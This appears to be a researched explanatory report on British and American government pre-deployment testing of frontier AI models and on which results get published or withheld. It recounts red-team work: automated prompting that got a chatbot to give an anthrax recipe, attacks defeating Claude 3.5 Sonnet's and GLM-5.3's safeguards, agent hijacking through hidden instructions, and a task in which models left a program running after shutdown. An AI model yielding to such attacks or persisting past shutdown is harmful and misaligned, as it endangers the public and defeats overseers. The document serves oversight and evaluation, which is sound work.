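# Nondisclosure and selective publication of government pre-deployment AI test results

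## Who tests AI models for governments, and who sees the results?

Two government bodies, one British and one American, test the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models), often before the public can use them. The models' developers give the testers access voluntarily. The tests examine, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Some results come out in detailed reports, some in a sentence or two, and some not at all. In June 2026, the US administration reportedly told its testers to stop publishing. Nondisclosure here means keeping a test result, or the fact that a test took place, from the public. Selective publication means releasing some results and not others, so the public record may not match what the testers found.

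### What a pre-deployment test involves

A pre-deployment test, or pre-release test, evaluates a model before its developer releases it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the method of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) during its first year. Most of the institute's work concerns cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, autonomy, and safeguards, but it also studies social effects such as manipulation.

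In a cyber test, the staff measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In a common format, they hide a "flag" in a target machine and have the model try to retrieve it, which makes scoring simple. For biology and chemistry, they ask the model for the instructions and troubleshooting that someone building a weapon would need, and grade the answers against rubrics written by specialists. For autonomy, they give it software tools and a long task and see how far it gets without human guidance. They also try to get past a model's safeguards, the measures that make it refuse or block dangerous requests. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts asking a chatbot for help with making anthrax. The chatbot refused, but they then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave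 them a recipe.

Testers need different versions of a model to measure what it can do and what it will agree to do. To measure ability, UK AISI wants a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and the means to switch off other safeguards. To measure the safeguards, it needs the version that customers will get. A test in which the safeguards held for a week therefore doesn't show what the model could do without them.

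Time is usually short because the release date is close. The institute aims to write and approve its methods, and even a draft report, before it receives the model, and then to test in tiers. It called this scheme an ideal it was still working towards. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two probing the model manually. A large jump in ability calls for full red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model at length, and perhaps for an "uplift" study, which compares people using the model with people using only existing tools such as a search engine. This work can take several weeks.

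These tests do not certify that a model is safe. UK AISI considered the science too young for that, and its leaders, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that they never endorse the safety of a particular model. The institute also conceded that its staff were still far from able to claim they could draw out every ability a determined attacker might. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that the model has it.

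### The two bodies

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during an international summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented it as a way to make the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent, after the taskforce had spent four months building a team. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, the responsible minister, Kyle (2025), stressed national security and protecting citizens from crime. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. A further £120 million followed in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

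The United States created its own institute at about the same time. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* recorded. This body has had three names:

- US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), until June 2025.
- Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.
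- Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), since autumn 2026. The federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, as Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported.

Published figures for the American budget differ because they count different sources of money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026, adding to the $10 million from Congress $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. It puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times that amount and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. Both budget ratios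 are consistent with UK AISI's £66 million, which was worth roughly $88 million in mid-2026. The £360 million that The New York Times mentions for UK AISI is presumably a total over several years.

Neither body can block a release by itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, said that the institute would not be a regulator or be responsible for release decisions. In reply to a parliamentary question about binding regulatory functions in October 2025, the government announced none (Lloyd, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach was due for review. The minister referred to existing law and continuing conversations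 about policy (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) suggests that the government was still asking companies to cooperate at the end of November.

The American position is similar. Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Other officials can impose restrictions. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but the testers played only a minor part in that decision.

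Governments' access to models before release depends on agreements with developers. US AISI announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. UK AISI describes itself as having privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless access varies widely between companies.

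Government testers depend less on the developer's consent after a model is released, because they can then use it much as any customer can. They do not need the developer to test an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download.

### Where a result can go

A result can take four routes, and many results take more than one.

Test results can go back to the developer. UK AISI asks for enough time to report before release, while the company can still make changes. Xander Davies, who leads one of its red teams, told The New York Times that the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, stated that the institute had identified a large number of vulnerabilities that developers addressed before release, but gave no figure or example. Developers may not learn everything. The institute does not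 want to reveal its full methods to them, and it was still working out how to tell a company about a finding that touches on national security.

Test results can also go to other parts of government. UK AISI shares its insights with departments and works with the national security agencies, and The New York Times reports that much of its research is shared only with certain agencies and companies. In the United States, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced a group for joint testing in November 2024. The original members included the Defense Department with its National Security Agency, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The Commerce Department gave CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations, in coordination with defence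 and intelligence agencies. Those agencies can use secret knowledge of real threats in a test, and results based on that knowledge will normally be secret too. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI's officials had more recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

A private briefing can become public if its recipient chooses to release it. On 29 November 2026, UK AISI wrote to the Prime Minister about the growing use of AI to build AI. The next day, the Prime Minister read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee and promised to release it that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The letter was a general warning rather than a set of test results for a particular model.

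The third route is a public report written by the government body that ran the tests, within any limits set by its agreement with the developer. The AI Safety Institute (2024) announced early on that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results and would restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information. This route has been closed in the United States since the halt of June 2026.

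Last, a result can appear in the developer's system card, the document that a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. The developer writes the card, so it chooses which government findings to include. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Readers can't tell from the cards whether CAISI found no vulnerabilities or the developers left them out.

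### What an outsider may meet

Published test results vary in how much they disclose. The fullest reports name the model, describe the tests, give the scores and state the limits. The two joint reports that the American and British institutes issued in late 2024 are the standard examples. Such reports give outside specialists enough detail to dispute the testers' interpretation of the results.

A summary gives conclusions without most of the workings. It may be a paragraph about one model in a system card, or it may pool results from many models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* describes a pooled report that combines two years of testing. Pooled results are useful for seeing where the technology is heading, but much less useful for deciding whether to rely on a particular model.

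Some results are published without the model's name. The New York Times withheld the name of a chatbot that gave out an anthrax recipe, for safety reasons. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years, but it did not name the models. Readers learn that a danger or trend is real, but they cannot connect it to a product or ask its developer what happened next.

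A bare statement confirms that a test took place but reveals little or nothing about the outcome. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had received Mythos and Fable before their release and that this had served "to identify risks in advance", but did not say which risks (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Often, nothing about a test is made public. UK AISI gives code names to each major company and each pre-deployment exercise, and it restricts information to named lists of staff, so even the existence of a test is confidential unless someone decides otherwise. Ilott and Leung counted 16 models evaluated in the institute's first year, while the institute's account of early lessons, from the same year, mentioned published results for four. The institute may therefore have disclosed nothing about up to 12 models beyond including them in a total. If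 nothing has been published about a model, it may be that no government tested it, that the testers found little, or that they found a serious fault, which the developer may or may not have fixed before release.

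## What did the joint US–UK reports of late 2024 reveal?

The two reports showed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 performed about as well on most tests as models already on sale. They also showed that known attacks usually got past Sonnet's safeguards.

US AISI and UK AISI published the first report on 19 November 2024. It covers an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October under the same name as its predecessor (here the "new" and "old" Sonnet). US AISI and UK AISI (2024), published on 18 December, covers o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. The developers saw the initial findings before release, but the public saw the reports only 28 days after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. Anthropic did disclose to customers that the first test had happened, in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*.

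Alongside the two technical reports, US AISI and UK AISI published shorter web summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

### How the institutes ran the tests

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then worked together on methods and interpretation, so the word "joint" could mislead. The regulatory news service MLex put it in quotation marks in the title of *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

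Most of the tests ran the model as an agent, meaning that it could take actions as well as answer questions. The testers' software sent the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed a command, which the software ran on an isolated virtual computer. The software then added the result to the record and prompted the model again, until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, the programming language Python and, for hacking tasks, a program for reverse-engineering software.

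Staff first used a separate set of practice tasks to look for faults in their own setup that might hold the model back. They fixed the faults they found and then ran the full tests.

The hacking scores use Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of ten attempts. This measure suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and can try again if it hasn't. It also gives higher scores than a single attempt would. On the American hacking tests, the new Sonnet scored 32.5% on Pass@10 and 26.5% on an average attempt.

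The institutes reported standard errors to show uncertainty. They divided the standard deviation of a model's scores across the tasks by the square root of the number of tasks (or, in the o1 report, of that number minus one). The standard error is large when there are few tasks. It is about 7 percentage points for a model that solves 13 of 40 tasks, and about 13 for one that solves 5 of 14. These figures mostly describe how the score might have changed with different tasks. They don't cover the effect of a different agent design.

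### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes tested the new Sonnet in four domains: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared it with the old Sonnet and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, though not every test included all three.

US AISI tested hacking skills with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. The new Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, and no model solved any of the 16 that took longer than 75 minutes.

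UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 that internal and external experts had written privately. Reviewers rated each one by the skill a person would need to solve it. The new Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 challenges at the "technical non-expert" level (such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security), compared with 82% for the old Sonnet and 52% for GPT-4o. At the "apprentice" level, which corresponds to one to three years of professional experience in security, the new Sonnet solved 36% of 14 challenges, the old one 29% and GPT-4o none. All the models failed three challenges at higher levels.

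UK AISI's staff then helped the new Sonnet with three challenges it had failed, but it still could not solve them. In one case they supplied the right strategy and an outline of the code, and the model could not turn them into a working attack. This result is more informative than the scores, since a real attacker would probably work alongside the model.

The published biology results come from US AISI alone. It used 1,166 questions from five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The benchmark's creators had also tested PhD-level biologists on the questions. With software tools, the new Sonnet did slightly better than the biologists on DNA and protein sequences. It roughly matched them at reading tables and did much worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. Without tools, it fell well below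 them on sequences too, so testing it only without tools would have understated what a user could get from it.

LAB-Bench, however, covers ordinary research. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that the published biology tests did not measure a model's knowledge of biological weapons or its ability to help with other plainly dangerous work.

To test AI development, US AISI gave the model nine tasks that required improving a machine-learning system. A score of 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting point, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The new Sonnet averaged 57% (standard error 7 points) and the old one 46% (standard error 5 points), a difference US AISI did not find statistically significant. On UK AISI's own tasks, the new Sonnet scored 66% in software engineering, against 64% for the old one, and 47% in general reasoning, against 35% for GPT-4o.

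The safeguard results were much clearer. US AISI sent the new Sonnet harmful requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities, and graded the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of the answers got the lowest grade. Under each of four attacks, at least half got a 4 or a 5. UK AISI's main attack got the model to comply with 78% of the harmful requests in a public set on the first try, and with 98% within five tries. When the model was working as an agent, a simple attack raised its compliance from 13% to 84%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

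US AISI used a language model to grade answers, which may have introduced errors. Staff had adjusted this grader to match their own grades on 50 sample answers, and it ended up giving the same grade on 32 of them and a grade within one point on 47. Agreement may have been lower on answers that staff hadn't used to adjust it. But errors of that size can't explain a rise from almost no helpful answers to more than half. UK AISI also checked its automatic grading by hand. It reviewed at least 80 compliant answers for most combinations of model, test and attack, and agreed with more than 90% of the grades.

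### OpenAI o1

The o1 report covers hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The comparison models were the new and old Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

OpenAI had supplied an early version with two important differences from the product. It made mistakes in calling software tools and formatting its output, and it lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. US AISI and UK AISI adjusted their software to help the model recover from its mistakes, but they cautioned that a version better adapted to tools might still score higher on many tests. They made no claims about any other version.

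On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, while the best comparison model solved 14. It solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of the others did. It was still solving challenges late in its 100-message allowance, after the other models had levelled off, so a longer allowance might have raised its score further.

The British results, unlike the American ones, favored the new Sonnet over o1. On UK AISI's challenges, Sonnet solved 90% at the non-expert level and 46% at the apprentice level, while o1 solved 79% and 36%. These gaps are mostly within the margin of error, and the two institutes used different challenges. Still, if only one institute had published its results, outsiders would have thought either o1 or Sonnet was the best hacker of the group, depending on the institute, and would not have known that the evidence was mixed.

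In biology, where the published results again come only from US AISI, o1 did worse than human experts in four categories and about as well as they did at reading tables. It matched the experts on the cloning questions when US AISI let it use tools and took its most common answer from 20 attempts. Most models scored lower when US AISI rewrote 200 sequence questions without the multiple-choice options, which suggests that the options had been helping them. Some of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379. US AISI said it remained uncertain what the results meant for real-world risk.

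On US AISI's machine-learning tasks, o1 averaged 48%, against 49% for the best comparison model. It scored 50% on UK AISI's software engineering tasks, compared with 67% for the new Sonnet, and 57% on general reasoning, compared with 58% for o1-preview. In one UK AISI test, the models had to work with software tools that might be faulty, and o1 succeeded 24% of the time and o1-preview 73%. The tool problems in the early version of o1 probably explain this gap, since it would be odd for a finished model to do so much worse than its preview. In another UK AISI task, the agent had to leave behind a program that would keep working after the agent was shut down, even if an adversary tried to stop it. o1 managed this in 11% of attempts and the new Sonnet in 21%.

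The main scores from the two reports are below. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models in the same report.

| Test | Institute | New Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
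| Improving machine-learning systems | US AISI | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### What the reports left out

The largest gap is in biology. Both reports state in identical words that UK AISI was not publishing its biology findings "at this time", and neither gives a reason. Six days before the Sonnet report, Ilott and Leung had written that the institute could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. UK AISI's biology tests usually concern weapons, so the withheld results were probably more directly relevant to that danger than the American ones.

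There are other omissions:

- **Expert opinions.** Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts. They gave US AISI their views on how realistic the challenges were and on what o1 might manage in real operations. The report describes this exercise but does not include the views.
- **Safeguards in o1.** There are no results and no explanation. A test of a version without its full safeguards would have been of little use to customers anyway.
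- **Chemistry.** Neither report has a test of chemical abilities, and readers can't tell whether UK AISI ran one.
- **Attacks and private challenges.** The institutes gave the attacks labels in place of descriptions, and they described only a few of the 32 private hacking challenges. Publishing more would have helped attackers, or let developers train future models on the answers.
- **Time and consequences.** The institutes wrote of a "limited period" of access without giving its length. They did not disclose what Anthropic or OpenAI changed in response to the findings, if anything.

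Some tests may also have produced no public report. According to Ilott and Leung, UK AISI had already carried out several joint testing exercises with the American government by 13 November 2024. Only two have a joint report, and the second covered a model that wasn't released until three weeks after that date.

### How reliable the numbers are

Many of the differences between models amount to one or two tasks. At the apprentice level, the new Sonnet solved five challenges (36%) and the old one solved four (29%). The new Sonnet's deficit on Cybench is one challenge. The web summaries give these percentages with a general warning that small differences may fall within the margin of error, but omit the standard errors.

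o1's lead on Cybench is better evidence than the overlapping error bars suggest. All the models attempted the same 40 challenges, so luck in the choice of challenges affected them all. o1 solved every one that its rivals solved and three more, including one that it solved in all ten attempts.

The December report also provides a check on the November one, because the institutes retested both versions of Sonnet. US AISI had meanwhile changed the limits on time and messages in its machine-learning tests. On the eight tasks that appear in both reports, the old Sonnet's average fell from 44% to 30% and the new Sonnet's from 58% to 49%, though neither model had changed. Test conditions and chance therefore moved the scores about as much as the upgrade from old to new Sonnet did, so a ten-point gap in this test is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

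There are also some plain mistakes:

- The Sonnet report's summary of findings gives the best comparison model 48% on the machine-learning tasks, but the detailed results give it 46%.
- The o1 report's summary gives o1 46% on apprentice-level hacking, but the results section and the web summary give 36%. The results section refers to 13 challenges, and no whole number of challenges out of 13 comes to 36%.
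- US AISI described o1's machine-learning average as covering nine tasks, but the detailed results list eight, and the average is correct only for those eight.

None of these changes the overall picture. In the Sonnet report, UK AISI also disclosed that it had run some software tasks fewer times than it intended and may have counted some technical failures as failures by the model. Outsiders can find and weigh errors like these only because the institutes published task-by-task results.

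### What readers could do with them

Both reports open with a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. US AISI and UK AISI called their findings preliminary and partial, and expected users to find more ways to improve the model's performance and defeat its safeguards.

The institutes also advised against using the scores to choose between products. They had tuned their agents to suit the two Sonnet models to avoid underestimating the new one, and this may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. They also did not adjust for the models' different running costs.

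The reports were more useful for judging what a new model added to existing risks. If criminals could already get the same help from GPT-4o or the old Sonnet, releasing another model with similar abilities would change little. On the published tests in late 2024, the new models' abilities were roughly similar to those of the older ones, apart from o1's cryptography results and the new Sonnet's work with DNA and protein sequences. Researchers could also check much of US AISI's work, since it relied on public benchmarks and described its changes to them. Companies planning to build products on Sonnet also had a clear warning to add their own protections.

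The relevance of the o1 results depended on how closely the test version resembled the product. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI's own safety data had a similar problem, because the figures in its system card did not reflect the model it had released. Mowshowitz also thought o1's scores on the company's risk tests were too poor to be taken seriously. The institutes were at least open about the mismatch in their own tests, but customers still could not learn from them how the finished o1 would have scored.

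The scores soon became outdated. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models were completing apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

Press coverage at the time focused on the cooperation between the two governments. MLex noted that they were publishing parallel results for the first time and that only the American biology results were public. Its later article, *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, described the Sonnet test as one of the first real signs of collaboration between national institutes, but one overshadowed by doubts about the future in both countries.

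The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was alarmed by the Sonnet report, which found that the model could match or beat experts at some work with DNA and proteins and that public attacks could defeat its safeguards. The group compared this combination to biologists offering terrorists free help in designing a virus. It argued that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall, and later versions would face long delays. It wanted Congress, at a minimum, to establish US AISI in law.

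The group was right about the safeguards, and UK AISI's own conclusion was nearly as blunt. Other companies' models were just as weak, which is little comfort. The comparison with a recall is harder to accept, because nobody had set a pass mark and so the model had not failed any test in the usual sense. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute had said that deciding in advance which results would count as dangerous was a long-term goal, and neither joint report contains such a threshold. Without one, a reader could cite the same pages as evidence that Sonnet was mostly below expert level or that it was a danger to the public.

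The published evidence does not fully support the biology half of the argument. The new Sonnet beat the experts in one category out of five, on questions about routine research. That result does not show whether it could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and UK AISI withheld the results most likely to bear on that question.

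## What did the United States publish from 2025, and why did it stop?

From January 2025 to early December 2026, the US testing body published six evaluations of named AI models, all of them Chinese and already available to the public. Its last report on an American model was on o1, in December 2024. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the body to pause its public reports. Three of the six evaluations came out after that, so the pause was narrower than press accounts suggest.

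### The six evaluations

CAISI, as the body was then called, published these reports:

| Published | Model and developer | Already available? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek, China) | Yes | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI, China) | Yes, since 6 November | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
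| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek, China) | Yes | Far behind GPT-5.5 on one software test, close to it in science (scores from a later report) |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | Yes, since 16 June | Probably the best open-weight model at its release |
| 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | Yes, since 16 July; model files due by 27 July | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well behind the best American models |
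| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | Yes, since 14 August | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

NIST's list of CAISI posts includes five of these evaluations. It omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has its own page, so other short evaluations may be missing too. The table leaves out guidance, research on testing methods and a 2025 post about CAISI's work with American developers, because none of these is a report on a particular model.

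For the first evaluation, CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. GovConExec's *NIST Review* reports that the DeepSeek models did worse on performance, cost, security and adoption. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* adds that CAISI found censorship in line with the Chinese government's narratives.

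CAISI considered Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics, but the scores it published are more mixed. Both models solved 40% of the Cybench hacking challenges. On CVE-Bench, a test built on known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%, which is more than a modest difference. On one of the two mathematics tests, Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5, with 93.1% against 91.8%.

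CAISI also measured agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points and download counts, which the 2024 reports had not covered. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points when staff asked in Chinese, and with 7% in English. A month after its release, the model had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point. These figures are more about competition between the United States and China than about danger.

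CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of the six, at 21 pages. It covers general ability, hacking, safeguards and "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. No publicly known hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

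CAISI combined its test scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model gets an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The method assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). CAISI then found the values that best fit the scores of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. The method can rank models that were not all given the same tests, but it reduces ability to a single number, so a model that is good at software and poor at science can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

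By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It was as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

A criminal might get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger American model that refuses. CAISI tested the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards (the filters around a model) switched off, so the scores are for versions that ordinary customers cannot get. In separate safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved writing a working attack. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can also remove its safeguards.

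### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Kimi K3 report was the first joint evaluation of a named model by the two governments' testers since o1. This time they tested the model after launch. Moonshot AI had launched it a week earlier but had not yet let people download its files, and the way the company hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on two hacking tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets towards a full attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running code of its choice on the target. The best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

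The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

That single success matters more than the averages. The institutes took it to mean that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once given a way in. They also cautioned that the simulated network has no defenders, does not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers deliberately included. Four closed models already on sale had completed the same test, the two best in six and seven attempts out of ten, but nobody can withdraw Kimi K3 once its files are public. The report opens with how far Kimi K3 trails the leading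 American models, so a reader who stopped there would miss this result.

These scores are somewhat uncertain. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench here but at 21.4% in a separate report six days earlier, and did not explain the difference in either report. Kimi K3's overall hacking rank is also based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'. Neither problem is nearly large enough to account for the gap with the American models.

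GLM-5.3 followed in the autumn. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates CAISI's assessment to 17 September and quotes its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own tests. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an obvious commercial interest in that comparison. CAISI's earlier results for GLM-5.2 were similar on writing attacks, though CAISI had found that model fairly resistant to publicly known tricks for defeating safeguards.

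In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 43.8% on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and GPT-5.5 scores 78%. The two are much closer on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where V4 Pro scores 90.4% and GPT-5.5 scores 95.5%.

### More than 40 completed, very few published

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Accounts that say CAISI *published* 40 evaluations are wrong.

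CAISI had published between 7% and 17% of its evaluations by then, depending on how they are counted. "More than 40" means at least 41, so these percentages are upper limits. By that date, CAISI had tested the models in three of the six reports (the first DeepSeek group, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro), which is about 7% of 41. Those three reports cover five models, so the share is 12% if models are counted instead. If the total includes the body's time as US AISI, the reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 also count, and the share rises to 12% of evaluations or 17% of models.

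The real share may be lower still. The word "such" in NIST's announcement follows a sentence about testing under agreements with developers, and all the agreements the government has announced are with American companies. On a strict reading, the 40 therefore exclude the Chinese models, and CAISI had published nothing from this group since January 2025. Counting the two reports from 2024 brings the share to about 5%.

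Dividing all six reports by 40 would give 15%, but the 40 is a total from May, and the six include reports on models that came out in the summer. CAISI has presumably completed more evaluations since May.

Readers also can't tell from the total how much work an "evaluation" involved. Three rounds of testing on successive versions of one model might count as one evaluation or as three. Some evaluations may have taken experts weeks, and others may have been automated runs on a product already on sale. CAISI needed scores for 35 models just to draw the chart of overall ability in its GLM-5.2 report, and many of those tests were probably routine. Other evaluations covered models that their developers had not announced, and CAISI could hardly have published those results at the time. The total also doesn't show how many tests found something alarming, which is what an outsider would most like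 to know.

### Why only Chinese models?

Six out of six is not a coincidence, since CAISI was also testing American models throughout this period.

There are some good reasons for the pattern. CAISI needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, so it owes the developer no confidentiality. It can also report a fault in an American model privately and have the company fix it before release. Nobody can fix a model this way once its files are on thousands of computers, and a public warning may be the only help its users get. Z.ai had published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so the public had less information about it than about models from the large American developers, whose system cards cover at least some of these subjects. Following the international competition is also part of CAISI's job. NIST said that one purpose of its agreements with developers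 was to gain a clear understanding of that competition.

A critic would answer that the result makes American AI look good. The published reports detail the flaws of Chinese products and mention American products mainly as the standard the Chinese ones fail to meet. An administration that wants the world to buy American AI has a strong reason to publish such reports and little reason to publish similar ones about the flaws of American products.

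OpenAI's gpt-oss is a useful test of these explanations because it is American and open-weight. CAISI evaluated it but published the scores only for comparison with Chinese models. If confidentiality were the whole explanation, CAISI could have published a report on gpt-oss too. The model was less capable than Kimi K2 Thinking on seven of the eight benchmarks CAISI published, which might be why it didn't get a report. But by CAISI's figures, gpt-oss had more than 20 times as many downloads in its first month, so its faults mattered to far more people.

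Despite confidentiality, CAISI has published some results for American models. The GLM-5.2 report gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI tested these American models with system-level safeguards off, which probably required the developers' cooperation, so it can publish even results obtained through special access. But it has not published a report on an American model that describes the faults it found and how much they matter.

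Confidentiality and CAISI's interest in foreign competitors probably explain most of the pattern, but the gpt-oss case suggests that they don't explain all of it. Whatever the motive, the public record is lopsided, and anyone who judged American models by the number of critical government reports about them would be badly misled.

### Executive Order 14409

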